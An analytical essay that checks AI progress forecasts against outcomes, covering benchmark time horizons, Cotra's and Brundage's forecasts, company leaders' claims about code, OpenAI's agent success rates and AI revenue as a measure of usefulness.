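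The scenario's time horizon forecast may soon look much worse too. On a central version of its path, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track. Because the path gets steeper, a delay of several months can produce a twentyfold gap in hours, so a good early grade is weak evidence of good later ones.

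A pace below 100% doesn't necessarily mean the authors' own forecasts were too early. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would automate coding in mid-2027, which suggests that Kokotajlo's forecast was somewhat too early and Lifland's was too late.

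### Cotra's ten tasks

In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. She scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models:

| Field | Task at 80% | August | Task at 20% | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not yet |
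| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or a very good visual novel | Not yet |
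| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Unclear |

Cotra's overall impression was that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but that figure depends heavily on which tasks count as done. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year. About 60% of the period had passed by 13 August, so at a steady rate roughly three tasks would have been done by then. Three were done or probably done, which is on schedule. Counting the mathematics paper makes four, or a third faster than expected, and also counting the birthday party makes five, or two thirds faster.

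The paper is an example of an unclear result. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with computer-checked proofs. But several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she considered the forecast beaten in spirit.

She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. For this and other reasons, she didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the near-complete automation of AI research, which she had put at 10% for 2026.

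### Two older records

Errors haven't always been in the same direction. In April 2016 Miles Brundage plotted the best median scores of AI systems on several dozen Atari games, where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional games tester. He extended the trend as a straight line and as an exponential, and soon after forecast a score of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. One new result was near the bottom of that range and another was near the top.

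His forecasts for 2017 did worse. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. (The score is 0.21 without a minor forecast that he counted after saying he would leave it out.) All his errors were forecasts of progress that didn't come in time. He had expected AI to master the game Montezuma's Revenge, essentially solve speech recognition, and do something really impressive in transferring skills between tasks. He had also expected a deep-learning program to finish in the top three of a StarCraft contest, but the best one came fourth.

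Extending trends again worked best for him. His worst forecasts relied on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a subject was. He forecast a median Atari score of 300% to 500%, and the best system reached 434%. But that system used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best comparable system reached only 223%. If his three forecasts of Atari scores had specified a fixed amount of computing power, all three would have failed and his Brier score would have been 0.30, worse than guessing.

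The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) covers a longer period. The report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 2026 results were weaker than usual, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

In 22 of the 23 misses, the predicted event hadn't happened by the deadline, or the graders couldn't establish that it had. This pattern follows largely from the form of the questions, so it is not strong evidence of a habit of expecting too much. A prediction that an event will happen within a year is graded correct even if the event happens in a month, so expecting progress to be slower than it is doesn't count as a miss. Brundage noticed the same asymmetry in some of his forecasts. The predictions also had no probabilities, so a 48% hit rate could mean overconfidence or a deliberate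 choice of bold predictions.

The grading was sometimes generous. One 2021 prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the record of 90.88% with a tenth of the record holder's weights. The report counted it as correct when a model with about a fifth of the weights reached 89.53%.

### What company leaders said

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it. That autumn he said the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. In October, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, judged the forecast false in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), even when read charitably as applying only to Anthropic.

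Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year after it was made. The writer, a technology blogger, had expected to find it laughable, but thought that AI might well be producing 90% or more of all new lines of code by then. But lines are a poor measure of work. If a programmer spends a day on ten difficult lines and lets AI write 90 lines of routine tests, AI has written 90% of the code but done much less than 90% of the work.

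The forecast did not come true by Amodei's deadline. By one measure, it may have come true after about 12 months, two to four times as long as he had said. That fits Todd's rule, but the rule is easy to satisfy because it allows anything from the stated time to three times as long.

Other leaders' claims are even harder to grade. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, predicted in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to WYSU's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). The grade could depend on whether development is measured in lines of code or hours of work.

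AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher than Todd. By September it had settled five forecasts, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The forecasts that failed include Amodei's claim about code, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The scenario's self-assessment rated its similar prediction, that AI in 2025 would function more like an employee, "fairly accurate".

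By design, the ledger lists the most prominent predictions, which are more likely to be extreme. Five cases are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if half of all such predictions came true, a sample of five would contain at most one correct prediction about 19% of the time.

Critics who look at other outcomes are even more negative. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes a writer who thinks people warning of AI catastrophe have been wrong "nearly without exception". That writer was judging their predictions about how governments and companies would behave, whereas Todd mostly counted benchmark scores and revenue, so both assessments could be right.

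A forecast's grade also depends on when it is graded. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, in which he predicted human-level AI by 2027. Using figures from spring 2026, it found AI revenue well behind his rough projection of about $100 billion a year, with OpenAI at $25 billion or more and Anthropic at about $20 billion. By July, the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion.

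### Does correcting for past errors help?

Cotra's record is a direct test of correcting for past error. In earlier years she had felt that she underestimated benchmark progress, but she reported in Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, except on FrontierMath. If she had corrected for that by expecting slower progress in 2026, her forecasts would have been worse, because her actual time-horizon forecast soon looked too low and the tasks she had forecast were achieved early or on time.

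The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey allow a more exact test. The next table shows the actual gain on each benchmark divided by the gain the median forecaster expected. Both gains start from the best scores after OpenAI announced o3 and are in log-odds for every benchmark except RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Actual gain divided by forecast gain |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 0.48 |
| FrontierMath | 1.04 |
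| RE-Bench | 1.06 |
| OSWorld | 1.37 |
| Cybench | 1.93 |

The geometric mean is 1.07, so the ideal correction would have been to expect gains about 7% larger. Using the scores before o3 as the starting point raises that correction to about 14%. A forecaster who remembered the large misses of 2022 and raised every expected gain by half would have done worse than one who made no correction. Raising every expected gain by a quarter would have barely changed the average error.

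Correcting for past error makes more sense for revenue, because forecasts were too low for 2025 and again for 2026. But the correction can still go too far. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 and now thinks that may be too high.

Many of the misses also share a cause. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. Reasoning models helped raise scores in mathematics, programming and long tasks together, so a forecaster who misjudged them was wrong about all three. For *n* forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent forecasts is

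n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI forecasts, but if it were 0.5, 20 misses would carry about as much information as two.

Reasoning models can't fully explain the underestimates, because Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users were already underestimating benchmark progress before these models appeared. Still, the underestimates amount to a handful of separate surprises rather than dozens. Brundage's errors for 2017 and the 2016 survey of AI researchers don't fit this pattern of underestimation. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concluded that the survey's dates for 32 milestones looked "just right".

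This evidence supports expecting progress over the next year to be perhaps 10% faster than an extension of the recent trend, which turns a forecast of 12 months into 11. Cotra's impression of her ten tasks would support expecting it to be at least a third faster, which turns 12 months into nine or fewer, but that impression depends on how she counted one or two unclear cases. Either correction is small compared with the errors on single benchmarks, where actual gains ranged from half the expected gain to almost double, so widening a forecast's range is more useful than shifting its centre.

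A forecaster who still uses the slower trend from before 2024 needs a larger change, but should make it by using the newer data. Adding a correction for having been too slow would then count the same mistake twice. By the end of 2025 Todd had stopped placing his forecasts halfway between the two trends and started thinking in log-odds, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that. Kokotajlo is also cautious about corrections, and moved his forecast for automated coding forward by only one month after taking the scenario's 75% pace into account.

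Long-range forecasts offer even less basis for a correction, because the only ones with a known outcome so far are those whose predicted event happened earlier than forecast.

When a company leader makes a narrow claim about products, such as Amodei's about code, doubling the stated wait is a sensible first guess. Doubling isn't safe for claims about general intelligence, where the stated wait may be wrong by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction precise enough to check and gave it a probability of about 6%.

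## From test scores to practical use

Amodei's forecast about code was hard to grade because writing code is only part of a programmer's job. The same problem arises whenever a forecaster infers that AI will do a job because it will pass a test. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which he made at a conference in Toronto while also saying that people should stop training new radiologists.

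He was roughly right about reading images, at least for narrow questions. In 2017 a Stanford team's network, CheXNet, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But such a program checks only for a short list of diseases, while a radiologist has to notice any abnormality in the image.

He was wrong about the profession. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Besides reading images, radiologists choose which scan to do, discuss the results with other doctors, carry out biopsies and take legal responsibility for their reports. If reading images took 40% of their time, a program that did all of it perfectly would let three radiologists do the work of five. If doctors then ordered two thirds more scans, hospitals would still need all five.

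Good test results were also weak evidence of how well AI would work in hospitals. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, not limited to radiology. Nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real clinical data.

Dwarkesh Patel's rule for this pattern is that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI quotes it in its review of the forecasts for 2025. For example, language models beat people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out. In 2025 the best models scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 81% for human experts. But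 on PaperArena, which is closer to actual research, the best system scored 39% and people with PhDs scored 84%.

The rule is incomplete as a forecast because Patel doesn't name a measure of usefulness or say what the people with long timelines predicted for it. The most direct measure would be how often AI finishes work that somebody needed done. Until September 2026, outsiders had almost no data on this.

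### What OpenAI's agents finish

That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported success rates for tasks that the company's researchers give to coding agents. An AI classifier uses records of the work to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in to help the agent at least once.

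The November update, also called *Research acceleration*, counts what agents complete on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The longer tasks improved more in log-odds, by 1.28 compared with 1.05. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
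|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They cover broad categories from August to October and may overlap with those for narrower categories. The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

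This order doesn't fit the verifiability rule very well. A computer can test code that runs a model more easily than it can judge a memo, yet agents did far better at communication. This may be because the code has to work inside a large and unusual system, and also because a mediocre memo still counts as a success while broken code does not.

OpenAI's September success rates left out every task whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If it could judge 60 of 100 tasks and 30 of those succeeded, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The omitted tasks are probably the ones without a clear right answer, where AI is likely to be weakest.

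An agent can be useful without finishing the job alone. If it does three hours' work and a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, the researcher has saved most of an afternoon, even though the task doesn't count as completed without help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. That result is striking, even though the researchers work for the company that makes the model and don't pay to use it.

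The benefit is harder to see in OpenAI's results. Between May and October, the time agents spent working per researcher rose 11-fold. But since August 2025, the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index, only 17% more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. The two figures use different sets of benchmarks, and most of the growth in agent use is too recent to have affected many finished models. Still, the scores show no sign that research became several times faster.

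### Is the real time horizon 30 times shorter?

OpenAI's figures gave critics of METR's graph something to compare it with. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argued in November 2026 that time horizons based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He made the comparison at 80% success:

1. He estimated what METR's tests would show for current models from their scores on the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.
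2. He estimated from OpenAI's success rates that its agents manage 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, which gave about nine minutes.
3. He divided the first estimate by the second. The benchmark horizon came out 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

The ratio was more than 100 against the original AI 2027 scenario. Naam also argued that these gaps were growing, because OpenAI's real horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or METR's trend implied.

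The gap's growth matters more than its size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's recent pace real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. A forecaster could allow for a constant gap of that size by adding 18 months to every date, but any fixed delay will eventually be too short if the gap keeps widening.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If the tasks of two to four hours count as 2.8 hours each and those of four to eight hours as 5.7, METR's S-curve can be drawn through the two rates for each month:

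| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| Benchmark horizon that doubles every 3.6 months | | | 3.8-fold |

The October result happens to match Naam's 16 minutes, but he got that figure only after adjusting OpenAI's success rates upwards, so agents probably do worse on short tasks than this curve predicts. The 80% horizons are also far outside the range of the data, and rounding in the published percentages could move them by up to about 30%.

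At 80% success, the check supports Naam, since the real horizon hardly grew while the benchmark horizon nearly quadrupled. At 50% success, it mostly doesn't support him, because the real horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The gap between the benchmark and real horizons is also smaller at 50%. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest tests put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the real one.

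The two levels differ because agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. That would make sense if many of the remaining failures had little to do with length. A request may be impossible or too vague to carry out, or the agent's tools may break. Naam adjusted for these problems and says that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such problems. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its unadjusted 80% horizon would be close to zero.

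Removing those requests from the calculation above raises the 80% horizon for October from 16 minutes to 44, which cuts the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. The March horizon becomes 19 minutes, so the horizon would have more than doubled in the seven months to October. The one-fifth figure is invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share. A comparison with human performance would help, because a new employee also fails at requests that make no sense, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

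Part of the gap may come from the definition of task length. METR bases it on people who are new to the code, and in its own check they took five to 18 times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time an experienced employee would take, adjusting for this difference shrinks a 33-fold gap to between two- and seven-fold. Naam acknowledges that definitions could account for a factor of ten, but he objects that the gaps are much larger. They are, but dividing out the factor of ten would still reduce a 33-fold gap to about three-fold. However, OpenAI describes the length only as the time "a human" would take. If the classifier estimates the time an outsider would take, the difference in experience explains none of the gap.

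A change in what people delegate can make a gap grow, while a fixed difference in definitions can't. OpenAI found that its researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Suppose that, among tasks of two to four hours, agents succeed at 60% of routine ones and 20% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from a fifth to half, the average success rate falls from 52% to 40% although the agents are no worse. If the agents also improve by ten points on both kinds, the average is 50%, which looks like a slight decline from 52%.

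But researchers may also learn which requests agents handle well and stop making the others. OpenAI warned in November that such changes might explain part of the improvement, in which case the agents' real progress was slower than the published rates suggest. The company could settle this by giving every new model the same set of old requests.

Naam makes a strong case against reading METR's graph as a description of office work. METR doesn't read it that way either, and expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam's factor of 33 is much less certain, and the evidence that the gap is widening depends mostly on measuring horizons at 80% success.

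### Realistic tasks and tasks that need judgement

Nathan Witkin had already criticized the tasks themselves, listing differences that METR had acknowledged between its original tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program can score all the work, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, a single mistake rarely means failure, and nothing changes unless the AI changes it. METR had also rated its longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thought METR should have made that its main result.

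That finding covers models up to early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now. It is better evidence that the headline horizon was too high for realistic work, but it doesn't show that progress on such work is slow. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though they started from different levels.

Witkin also worried that models had been trained on the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from its main collection. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would make the measured horizons too long by an unknown amount.

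He also objected that METR paid its human testers by the hour, which rewards slow work and would make tasks look longer than they are. But METR gave the fastest person to complete each task a bonus of one hour's pay for every hour the testers took on average. On a task that took four hours on average, someone who dawdled for two extra hours would gain two hours' pay but risk losing a bonus worth four. With about three people per task, the bonus probably weakened the incentive to work slowly without removing it.

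Kinniment and colleagues partly addressed the complaint about realism in METR's November 2026 tests by adding tasks that a program can't mark. In one, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

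The models had improved, though. A year earlier, every design had been "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be above the bar without being useful. Moving between these grades in a year doesn't sound slow, but the grades have no units, so nobody can calculate a doubling time or compare the pace with progress in coding.

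There are also very few of these tasks, and METR mostly estimated how long they would take people. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends in work of this kind to remain hard to establish. So the results support the verifiability rule's claim that such tasks come later, but they don't show how much later.

OpenAI's researchers report a similar weakness in agents, which they think are worse than people at choosing which ideas to pursue. Those who worked on pre-training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

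METR has also tried to measure useful research in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Each further 1% cut took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The six models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

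This is a hard test because the models started from a program that experts had been improving for almost two years. It covers only one contest, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. But it includes the cost of failed ideas and of the computing power for experiments, which a success rate leaves out. The test is also scored automatically, so verifiability alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will be worth its cost.

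### What revenue measures

Revenue is the best evidence against Patel's rule, because few customers keep increasing their spending on a tool that doesn't help them. If usefulness had grown as slowly as people with long timelines expected, revenue should have fallen short of the optimists' forecasts. Instead, the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2025 was about twice what the AI Digest respondents had forecast, even though most of them expected rapid progress. Epoch AI suggested that AI might be becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted.

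Patel's defenders can point out that revenue can grow quickly and still be small. It rose 4.8-fold in 2025, to $30 billion, but that was less than a thousandth of what the world's workers earn. Even the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 is well under 1% of those earnings. Someone could therefore accept the revenue figures and keep the rule if they measure usefulness by the share of human work that AI can replace, but not if they measure it by the rate of growth.

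Revenue also measures what customers paid rather than what they gained. A company may buy subscriptions for all its staff because its competitors have, and find out two years later whether they helped. Annualised revenue is calculated as if these trial purchases will continue. Revenue can also understate the benefits of AI, because it excludes free chatbot use and AI companies' use of their own systems. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

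Falling prices make the comparison harder still. If a task costs a tenth as much as last year and customers run ten times as many, revenue stays the same while the amount of work done rises tenfold. The benefit may rise by less, because people tend to use a cheaper tool for less important things.

METR examined this problem in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, which separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in the value of all the work. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a charting tool in one hour that would have taken her 20 hours without it. She is 20 times as fast on that task, but without AI she would never have built the tool. She would have spent the hour on something nearly as valuable, so the gain in value might be only 10% or 20%.

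METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was so large, and these workers are in the fields where AI is strongest. But even a 1.4-fold gain in early 2026 would be large for a technology that had just begun to finish long tasks on its own.
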